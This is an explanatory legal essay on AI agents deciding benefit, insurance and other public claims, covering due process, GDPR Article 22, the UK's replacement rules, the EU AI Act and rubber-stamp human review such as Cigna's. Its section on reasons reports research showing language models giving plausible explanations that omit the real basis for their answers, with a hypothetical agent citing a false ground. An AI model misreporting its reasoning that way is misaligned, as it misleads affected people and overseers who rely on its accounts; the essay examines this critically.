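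Software may still collect records and recommend a denial. An insurer may also reject a claim automatically for reasons other than medical necessity, such as a policy that doesn't cover dental work. But a system that held up treatment while a doctor reviewed the problems it flagged could violate the ban on delay even before the doctor had decided anything.

It is less clear whether insurers may automate approvals. An approval doesn't deny, delay or modify care, but a sentence reserving every "determination of medical necessity" for professionals could, read literally, include a decision to approve. The better reading is probably that insurers may, since the law is meant to protect patients from refusals.

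A Delaware law effective 23 April 2026 bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, or using those professional titles, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law does not list tasks that software may not perform. However, other laws already reserve certain work for licence-holders, and an AI agent can't get around them by obtaining its own licence. A hospital can still use software to help a licensed doctor. Bills in some states would similarly bar AI from serving as a company director.

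The US statutory language on AI and nuclear weapons is weaker than the subject might suggest. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared a policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

This is a statement of policy that sets no penalty and does not expressly ban any system. It assumes that the President makes the decision and requires human action in carrying it out. It does not stop software from advising the President or assessing whether an attack is under way, which could strongly influence the decision. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

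### The benefits agency under both kinds of law

The hypothetical benefits statute neither authorises a computer to make decisions nor requires a person to make them. Under the Australian drafting guidance, that would be sufficient reason for the agency to seek new legislation before letting the AI agent end payments.

If the legislature copied section 6A, the warehouse worker's letter would count as the director's decision. The worker could no longer win by showing that nobody had opened the file, but three other arguments would remain:

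- The director never made the required arrangement, or the vendor controlled the program in practice. A contract that lets the vendor change the AI agent without the director's agreement would support this.
- The evidence could not justify the result, as with Robodebt's averages.
- The AI agent treated ending the payment as automatic once it found that the worker could work, although the statute gives the director a choice.

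In the UK, the worker would first ask whether the benefit is on section 2's list and which officer was responsible for the computer. In the United States, a new statute would also have to comply with the constitutional limits on private vendors.

German social benefits come under a separate code, which allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Conflicting medical evidence about a back injury is an obvious reason. The agency must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. If section 35a applied instead, it would rule out full automation because the director has discretion. Under Canada's directive, ending a disabled person's main income would probably score at level 3 or higher, which would require a person to make the final decision.

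SB 1120 does not cover the agency, because the worker is not asking an insurer to approve treatment. Delaware's law would matter only if the benefits statute required a report from a licensed physician, because an AI agent could not supply one.

The legislature could still borrow California's method and provide that only a caseworker who has considered the recipient's evidence may end, reduce, suspend or delay a disability payment on medical grounds. The AI agent could still collect records, recommend terminations and confirm that payments should continue. If it recommended ending 5 percent of the 200,000 payments each year, caseworkers would have 10,000 files to decide, or about 40 each working day. That is far less work than reviewing everyone, and caseworkers would spend their time on the cases where a mistake would deprive someone of their income.

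## What the person affected can demand: a hearing, reasons, a human

People who lose a benefit keep some procedural rights even where a statute lets a machine make the decision. In the United States, the most important of these come from the Constitution, which bars the federal government and the states from taking "life, liberty, or property" without due process of law. A disability payment is property in this sense if the law entitles the recipient to it. Congress could authorise an AI agent to end these payments, but the agency would still have to use a fair procedure.

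### How much procedure is due

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required New York to give welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. Recipients had to be able to speak to the decision-maker and question the witnesses against them. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court refused to extend this rule to disability benefits and set out a test that courts still use.

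George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. Four years later, a state agency reviewing his case sent him a questionnaire and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then sent him a letter saying that his disability seemed to have ended, giving its reasons and inviting more evidence. Eldridge replied that the agency had misdescribed his back condition. The payments stopped anyway, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first.

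The Court weighed three factors:

1. The private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose and for how long.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and how far more or different procedure would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra procedure.

Eldridge lost by six votes to two. The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on poverty, so a temporary loss would usually do less harm. It also thought that officials could decide disability cases from written medical reports, whereas welfare cases often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped.

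Lawyers usually cite *Mathews* for the hearing that Eldridge was refused, but he had other protections. A doctor and a trained evaluator had assessed his file, and he could see the evidence and respond to it before his payments ended. He could also have had a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won. The warehouse worker got 30 days' notice of a decision based on a file that nobody had read. If the letter gave no reasons and no way to reply, *Mathews* would give the agency little support.

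### The balance with an AI agent

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that each year the AI agent ends 10,000 monthly payments of $1,500, 800 of them wrongly. The agency is considering two safeguards.

| Invented figures | Written reasons and a chance to reply | A hearing before the payment ends |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A caseworker checks each case during the 30-day notice period | An official hears each recipient, and payments continue for four more months |
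| Staff cost | $1.5 million | $12 million |
| Extra payments to people who can work | None | $55.2 million |
| Wrong terminations prevented | 500 | 700 |

The written procedure costs $3,000 for each wrong termination it prevents. Hearings would prevent 200 more, but at an extra cost of nearly $330,000 for each additional one prevented. On these figures, a court would probably require the written procedure and leave hearings until after termination, as in *Mathews*.

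The result depends heavily on the error rate. If 64 percent of the terminations were wrong and each safeguard caught the same share of mistakes as before, the extra cost of hearings would fall to about $20,000 for each additional mistake prevented. Courts don't do this arithmetic, and they also consider harm that is hard to price, such as losing a home. But an agency that has never tested its AI agent doesn't know the error rate, so it is in a weak position to argue that more procedure would be pointless.

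Reversal rates on appeal are a poor substitute for testing a system's accuracy. In *Mathews*, the parties proposed rates ranging from 3.3 percent to 58.6 percent, depending on which cases they counted. Many people with good cases never appeal, and the people who do appeal may have stronger cases than average.

AI agents also shift the balance towards recipients in two ways. One faulty instruction can cause the same mistake in thousands of files, so one recipient's reply exposing it can lead the agency to correct the rest. An agency whose software writes individual letters to 200,000 people can also hardly argue that including reasons would be too much work.

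### MiDAS in Michigan

An error rate of 64 percent is plausible. Michigan spent nearly $45 million on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it began using to detect unemployment fraud in October 2013. Officials had expected automation to eliminate 400 jobs, a third of the unemployment agency's staff. According to Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State*, MiDAS accused between 34,000 and 50,000 people of fraud in two years.

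MiDAS treated a mismatch between a claimant's information and other records as fraud. It also averaged a claimant's income over each quarter, so someone who truthfully reported no earnings in some weeks could look like a fraudster. Robodebt later did much the same with annual income. The agency that used MiDAS posted accusations on a web portal that many people no longer checked, added a 400 percent penalty, then took money from wages, tax refunds and bank accounts. One claimant, Barbara Hills, had to contest ten accusations that all arose from the same mistake.

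*The Automated Administrative State* reports that by August 2017, the agency had reviewed its fraud cases and reversed 64 percent of them. Other published error rates reach 93 percent, partly because some cover only cases the software decided alone. The agency promised to refund $21 million, but by then some people had gone bankrupt or become homeless.

The litigation led by Grant Bauserman matters because refunds don't compensate for losses like these. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the time limit for suing ran from when the agency seized a person's money, not from its earlier fraud notice. In 2022 it held, 4–3, that people could claim damages from the state for violating the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. The state settled for $20 million. Other states' courts do not have to follow the 2022 ruling, and the US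 Constitution does not by itself allow a damages claim against a state.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into fixed tiers. The residents who sued had lost an average of 43 percent of their care. One amputee lost hours because the algorithm recorded no "foot problems".

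The plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, found many of the faults by comparing the code and its handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked for help. In court, he had the algorithm's author, Brant Fries, work through plaintiff Ethel Jacobs's case by hand, and Fries found a mistake the state had missed. As *The Automated Administrative State* recounts, a federal judge barred the state from automating these decisions until it could explain the reasons for them. A state judge later stopped the system because the state had never told the public during rulemaking that an algorithm would replace human decision-makers.

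Idaho built its own tool for setting care budgets, so it could not blame a vendor, but employees questioned under oath still blamed one another. The state also refused to explain cuts, claiming the formula was a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court found that more than 18 percent of the records used to build the tool contained incomplete or unbelievable information. The state had adopted the tool knowing that up to 15 percent of recipients would get too little money.

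The Idaho court held that the state had arbitrarily deprived people of property by using such an unreliable tool. It treated the notices as a separate violation, because people who did not know why their budgets had fallen could not challenge the cuts. It urged the state to test the tool regularly and to set up an appeals process that could correct the "inevitable errors".

### Teacher scores in Houston

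In the Houston case, the school district used a private company's software to score teachers by comparing their students' test progress with the state average. In 2012 the district set a goal of retaining no more than 15 percent of the teachers rated ineffective. Teachers could not see the code or recalculate their scores, and because the scores depended on one another, an error in one could change them all.

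In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, and the district then settled. The judge wrote that if an agency bases such decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The company could therefore keep its code secret, but the district might then be unable to use the scores to dismiss anyone.

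The teachers also argued that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions, but the judge rejected this argument. As *The Automated Administrative State* explains, the judge thought a system could pass that test even if it was right only a little more than half the time. The warehouse worker therefore has a better chance of winning by showing that the procedure left no way to find and correct errors than by showing that the AI agent often makes them.

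The Arkansas, Idaho and Houston rulings required procedures that let people find mistakes, but none required a human decision-maker. Such procedures may be harder to provide with an AI agent. Fries could check Jacobs's result by hand because the algorithm was a formula. A language model performs far too many calculations to check by hand, and running it again may produce a different answer. The warehouse worker would have to rely on whatever the agency had recorded of the first run.

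### Reasons and plausible explanations

Notice is of little use without reasons. American courts also need reasons to review a decision, because under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) they judge an agency's action by the grounds the agency gave for it, not ones its lawyers think of later. British and Australian judges have not recognised a general duty to give reasons, but statutes often require reasons, and in Britain fairness may also require them in a particular case.

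The Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* names reason-giving and democratic deliberation as the two features critical to the legitimacy of agencies' decisions. It warns that publishing code and data is not enough if the people affected cannot make sense of them. The paper discusses how agencies make rules, but this warning applies equally to individual decisions. The worker needs to know which evidence counted against continuing the payment, and the source code would not show that.

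A language model can easily write a clear letter explaining a decision, but the letter may not describe how the AI agent reached that decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern.

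Suppose the letter to the warehouse worker cites a clinic note about lifting boxes, but the AI agent ended the payment because the worker had not answered an earlier letter. The worker might spend the 30 days getting a doctor to explain the note, when proof of a wrong address would have saved the payment. The explanation would leave the worker worse off than no explanation, even if it was well written and the note was real.

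American law gives the worker a good argument. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was "contrived". But the Court stressed that the case was unusual, and judges normally don't look behind an official's stated reasons. An agency could also argue that people give tidy explanations for decisions they made on instinct.

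That comparison is weaker than it looks, because an official who signs a letter has at least considered the stated reason and accepted responsibility for it. If nobody has read the file, the agency has only the AI agent's text. A court that treated the text as if an official had adopted it would be checking only whether someone could have reached the result for that reason, and *Chenery* requires more.

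The agency could make its explanations more reliable by testing them. If it removes the clinic note from a copy of the file, runs the AI agent several times and still gets the same result, the note probably did not decide the case. It could also require the AI agent to record findings on each legal condition first, and have separate software end the payment only if those findings justify it. The agent might still reach a finding for a reason it did not record, but the agency could no longer end the payment on a ground missing from the letter.

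### Article 22 in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never objects.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision automatically if:

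- this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must supply the safeguards. The regulation's preamble suggests that these should include human intervention, but Article 22 itself does not require it. The rule is stricter for health data, where the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

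A European benefits agency would have to rely on a law of this kind, because it has no contract with the warehouse worker and consent means little from someone who depends on the payment. The GDPR protects only human beings, so the manufacturer's steel supplier could not use Article 22 if it is a company, but a self-employed driver whom the purchasing agent rejected might be able to.

### When a score is the decision

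Organisations could easily avoid Article 22 if one could produce a score and another could have an employee act on it. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a woman would repay her debts, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. It also refused to disclose how it weighted her data, calling the weighting a trade secret.

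The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA would have no duties under Article 22 and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. A vendor that sells "ability to work" scores to benefits agencies could be in SCHUFA's position, even if an official signs every letter. The ruling leaves open how strongly the recipient must rely on a score for its calculation to count as an automated decision.

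The GDPR entitles a person affected by such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-rating company, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found that the customer could not afford it. The Court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula does not qualify, because few people could understand it. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

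The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation that merely sounds plausible would not comply. This answers the question about language models more clearly than anything in American law. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. An agency would learn this by removing the clinic note and running the AI agent again.

### Proposed changes in the EU

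In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are allowed. It would also let the contract exception apply even where a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, criticised this as a move away from the general ban.

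The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, also objected. In their joint opinion, they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle as the Court of Justice has interpreted it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. They also called for clearer wording (EDPB and EDPS, 2026, press release).

Member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council, have moved towards the authorities' view. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) described a compromise that keeps the prohibition with limited exceptions. But a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) retained the Commission's point about contracts. Under that draft, an organisation could automate a contractual decision that a human could also have made, but it would have to choose the least intrusive of several equally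 effective automated methods. This matters more to banks and insurers than to a benefits agency, whose decisions are not based on contracts.

The Council of the EU settled its negotiating position on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, which the campaign group noyb analysed in *Ranking* (2026). The Parliament's negotiations have paused because its largest political group is split, according to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

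### The United Kingdom's replacement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D in the British version of the GDPR. The new articles have applied since February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, provided that they have a lawful basis for using the data and offer safeguards. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

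The old restrictions largely survive for sensitive data, including health data. An organisation can use such data in an automated decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A shop could let software refuse a customer credit based on income alone, but a benefits agency whose AI agent reads medical records would still need a legal basis such as section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998.

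A decision counts as automated under the new rules if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means. The British rules are more generous than the EU's in one respect, because the right to human intervention also covers decisions that a law authorises.

### The worker's position in each system

None of these laws creates a general right to have a human make the decision, although some scholars argue for one.

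| Law | What the warehouse worker could probably demand | When a machine may decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| US due process | Reasons and a chance to reply before the payment ends, then a hearing | No general ban, but the procedure must be fair |
| EU, Article 22 | The safeguards in the authorising law, and an explanation of how the agency used the data | When a law authorises it in the substantial public interest |
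| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Information, a chance to make representations, and human intervention | When a law authorises it and there is a substantial public interest |

The American rule may help the worker most in practice, because it applies before the money stops. The European and British rights to human intervention can come into play after the automated decision, when the worker may already be behind on the rent. They also depend on the worker asking, and as the MiDAS case showed, people may not learn of an accusation until the money is gone.

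An agency can avoid most of the European and British rules by involving an official in every case, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. This would help the warehouse worker only if the official read the file and was free to disagree with the AI agent.

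## When human approval is real and when it is a formality

Most of the laws described so far let an AI agent propose a decision if a person then makes it. An agency can therefore avoid many legal problems by having an official approve each draft. If the official has no power to refuse, or only seconds to look, the approval counts under some legal tests but not others.

### What a reviewer needs

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, set out criteria for "meaningful" human involvement in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ("ADM" is automated decision-making.) Two other documents add to them: the ICO's audit advice in *Human review*, and a 2019 ICO post that Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, summarised. Together they give a reviewer five things:

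- Authority to refuse. If the caseworker rejects the AI agent's proposal, the payment continues.
- Information. The caseworker can open the medical records and the recipient's replies, and doesn't have to rely on the AI agent's summary of them.
- Competence. The caseworker knows the disability rules and also knows what the system tends to get wrong.
- Time. The caseload is small enough for the caseworker to give each file proper attention.
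- No penalty for disagreeing. Reviewers have to be confident that overriding the system will not count against them.

An agency can break the last condition without meaning to. If accepting a proposal takes ten seconds and rejecting it takes 20 minutes of form-filling, every rejection makes a daily target for closed files harder to meet.

The review must also come before the decision takes effect, while the reviewer can still change it. Helping to design the system doesn't count, because designers never see the individual case. The ICO expects organisations to record how the person took part, and to meet its criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The ICO opened a consultation on this guidance in March 2026, and says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it will inform a statutory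 code of practice.

### Asking who signed, or who decided

A decision passes a formal test if an authorised person approved it. The court applied such a test in *Consumers' Research* when it held that the FCC's approval was enough, however readily the FCC gave it. Formal tests are easy to apply because a court can look at a document instead of questioning an official about how carefully they considered the decision. They also suit people who have to rely on a signature. The manufacturer's steel supplier can see that a manager signed the contract but cannot tell how carefully the manager read it.

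A cursory approval satisfies a formal test as well as a careful one does. Under a substantive test, the person must have really influenced the result. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a test of this kind with the phrase "meaningful human involvement". The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in the SCHUFA case by asking how strongly the lender relied on the score.

The choice of test can change the result, as the ICO found when it looked at recruitment software. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, since a hiring manager chose the candidates, but the evidence suggested that the tools were making the decisions in practice. In one case study, software rated applicants red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review all the scores, but concentrated on the green applicants and only glanced at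 the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had clicked the button to reject those applicants.

A single process can therefore produce human decisions for some people and automated decisions for others. The applicants whom the software rated lowest were the least likely to get a human review, although they had the most to gain from one. A benefits agency could easily skip human review for recipients whose files the AI agent marks for termination.

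### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with the problem mainly through the design of the system. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies such a system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

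- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it; and
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The organisation using a high-risk system has its own duty under *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

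Unlike the ICO's criteria, neither article limits caseloads or protects a reviewer who disagrees, although a court might read adequate time into "support". The duty on automation bias is also odd, because the supplier must make reviewers aware of a tendency that depends largely on how their employer runs the office. The supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the benefits agency decides how many files each caseworker must clear in a day. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

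Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for these uses in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A European agency that installed an AI agent in 2027 might have almost three years before Article 14 applied to it. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime. The proposed changes to it are separate from the Omnibus on AI.

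### What experiments show about reviewers

These rules assume that a person with the right powers will catch a machine's mistakes. Green (2021) tested that assumption against the research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which covers 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people cannot reliably perform the role that any of these three groups of policies gives them.

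Some reviewers agree with a system too easily, and others overrule it in the wrong cases. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explaining a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

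Green also objects that these policies shift blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system, and later the police chief, blamed the officers who had used it. A caseworker who approves termination letters at high speed could be blamed in the same way, even though the director bought the AI agent and set the workload.

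Green complained that none of the policies defined "meaningful", which the ICO's criteria now partly address. The evidence about reviewers is harder to rebut. It is fairly old, and much of it concerns simple risk scores, but 2026 studies of newer systems mostly had similar results.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants could answer or decline questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible shortcut. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In another, the share of correct answers fell from 28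 to 10 percent when AI was available, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

Financial incentives helped only a little. When participants won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with AI got 17 percent right and those without it got 33 percent. The last experiment is closest to a caseworker's situation because the advice appeared on the screen whether or not anyone asked for it. Without money at stake, the share of questions participants declined to answer fell from 35 percent to 1 percent.

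Film trivia is very different from a disability file, and the participants were not trained officials. Because the questions were chosen to make the model fail, the experiments also can't measure how many errors a caseworker would miss. But the willingness to say "I don't know" matters a great deal in a benefits office, where it means sending a file back for more evidence.

Presenting AI advice better may not solve the problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75 percent of the time. The researchers varied how detailed its advice was and whether it came with an explanation. These changes affected how often people agreed with the AI, but not how well they told its good advice from bad.

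AI agents make the reviewer's task harder in other ways. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention to them. An agent also produces far more material than a person can read, including plans, searches and exchanges with other software. Over time, reviewers lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work. A caseworker who has not weighed conflicting medical reports for two years will be worse at noticing when the agent has weighed them badly. The paper is an argument, and some of its evidence comes from software developers' accounts of their own work, but its concern about skills goes back to 1980s research on automation.

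Mitchell and colleagues suggest pausing deliberately at important steps, rotating reviewers and giving them regular practice without the system. Green points to another promising method, in which people record a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. The warehouse worker's caseworker would read the evidence, write down whether the worker could do a job, and only then open the draft letter. This takes much of the time the AI agent was supposed to save, so agencies may be reluctant to adopt it.

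Caseworkers may be especially slow to question software that seems only to apply the law. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raises this possibility about Avola, a tool that supports decisions on benefits. Officially, caseworkers have the final say, but if they fail to recognise an error, an eligible person may lose a benefit. The study analysed how this safeguard could fail but did not measure how often it does.

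### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna had a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. The doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 25,000 hours it would have taken to spend five minutes on each claim.

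Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* describes denials that, on paper, a Cigna doctor had approved every time. It quotes a former Cigna doctor who described the process as clicking and submitting, and said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

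When Cigna members sued, the company replied that it used the technology to check the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, The Hospitalist reported. If so, the software may have applied a fixed rule that needed no medical judgment. In that case, the doctors' approval added nothing, and patients who believed a doctor had considered their case were mistaken. An insurer that thinks some denials don't need a doctor can ask legislators to change the requirement.

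### A thousand files a day

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent prepares 1,000 benefit decisions a day, and four reviewers work seven hours each to check them. The reviewers have 1,680 minutes in total, or 1.68 minutes per file. If a file runs to 40 pages, that is about two and a half seconds per page.

Suppose 5 percent of the proposals, or 50 a day, are wrong, and the reviewers catch 30 percent of those. They correct 15, and the other 35 wrong decisions go out.

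Even this assumes that reviewers never reject a correct proposal. If they wrongly overturned just 2 percent of the 950 correct ones, they would add 19 new mistakes, more than the 15 they fixed. The agency would then send out 54 wrong decisions a day, compared with 50 with no review at all. Green's judges show why an agency needs to measure both how often reviewers approve wrong proposals and how often they reject correct ones.

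The agency could use the same staff differently. Suppose 200 of the daily proposals would end or cut a payment, and 20 of those are wrong. The other 800 would continue a payment, and 30 of those are wrong. With more time per file, reviewers might catch 70 percent of the errors in the files they review. For simplicity, the table assumes that they overturn no correct proposals.

| Invented figures, per day | Review all 1,000 files | Review only the 200 proposals to end or cut a payment | Review 200 files chosen at random |
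|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each reviewed file | 1.68 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
| Share of errors caught in reviewed files | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Payments wrongly ended or cut | 14 | 6 | About 17 |
| Payments wrongly continued | 21 | 30 | About 26 |
| All wrong decisions | 35 | 36 | 43 |

Reviewing only the adverse proposals leaves the total number of errors almost unchanged, but it cuts the number of people who wrongly lose money by more than half. It also results in nine more mistaken payments a day, which cost the public money but don't leave anyone unable to pay the rent.

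Random sampling is the only one of the three options that gives the agency a fair picture of all the AI agent's work at a reasonable pace, even though it looks like the worst choice in the table. It can also expose a faulty instruction, which the agency can then correct. The measured error rate will still be too low because reviewers miss some errors. In this example, they would find seven errors in 200 files, or 3.5 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent.

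A sensible agency would combine the two methods. If each review took 7.5 minutes, the four reviewers could check all 200 adverse proposals and 24 randomly chosen others a day. In a month of 20 working days, they would check 480 of these others, enough to notice a serious problem.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, decisions on the files that nobody reviews are automated decisions. This includes approvals, because granting a benefit also affects someone's legal rights. The agency would need a law that allows it to automate these decisions, and would have to provide the required safeguards.

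The 70 percent figure is a guess, but a plausible one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the American food benefit programme, assumes that checking each possible error flagged by an AI system takes five minutes and that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors they check. Those reviewers know which figure to check, which is easier than judging whether a back injury prevents someone from working. At five minutes a file, reviewing all 1,000 would take 12 people.

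### Signs that approval is a formality

Near-total agreement with an AI agent suggests that human approval is a formality, but the approval rate is hard to interpret on its own. In the example, reviewers who catch 30 percent of the errors approve 98.5 percent of the proposals, while perfect reviewers would approve 95 percent. This gap narrows as the agent improves, so the approval rate becomes a weaker measure of the quality of the review. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO's position in 2019 was that a decision may count as solely automated when reviewers both routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it.

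Very short review times are stronger evidence that approval is a formality, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But a caseworker can easily fake a longer review by leaving the file open during lunch. Batched approvals and records of which documents the reviewer opened, and in what order, are harder to explain away.

A lack of recorded reasons is another sign that approval is a formality. The ICO tells organisations to log each override and the reason for it. This is useful, but if caseworkers have to explain only their disagreements, agreeing becomes the easier option. It would be fairer for them to give a short reason for every termination, naming the evidence that persuaded them. The AI agent must not write the reason for them.

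The most direct check is for the agency to give reviewers some test files with planted errors and count how many errors they find. For example, a reviewer who approves continued payments to someone whose file records their death last year has probably not opened the file. The agency would have to keep the test files out of the payment system.

Someone in the warehouse worker's position can usefully ask when the reviewer opened the file, when they gave approval, which documents they opened, and what reasons, if any, they recorded.

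### People without AI also make mistakes

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that this sets too high a standard. Caseworkers without software also misread files, follow their prejudices and run out of time. Green accepts that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants.

Child protection offers good evidence for the reply. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) uses California's records for 2014 to 2019 to show that most children with a first confirmed case of abuse or neglect had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Not all of the decisions against investigating were mistakes, given how little the social workers knew and how few families they could visit, but the children still suffered from the lack of an investigation.

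Grimon and Mills also ran a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could look at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk that a child would be removed to foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children in that group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The social workers did not simply follow the score. The researchers estimate that people with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but the trial did not test this directly because no group had its cases decided by the algorithm.

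This is the best evidence here that human judgment can improve on a machine's output, but few approval screens provide the same conditions. The social workers knew things the algorithm did not, discussed each family as a group, and could choose whether to consult the tool. The tool gave them a number to consider, whereas the caseworker in the benefits agency works alone on a finished letter that needs only a click.

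Before relying on human review, the benefits agency could run a similar comparison on old files, measuring the errors of caseworkers alone, the AI agent alone, and caseworkers checking the agent's proposals. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before using the system. If the AI agent did better alone than with a hurried reviewer, that would be a reason to give reviewers more time or to ask the legislature for authority to automate, but it would not entitle the agency to keep the hurried reviewer and describe the decisions as made by humans.

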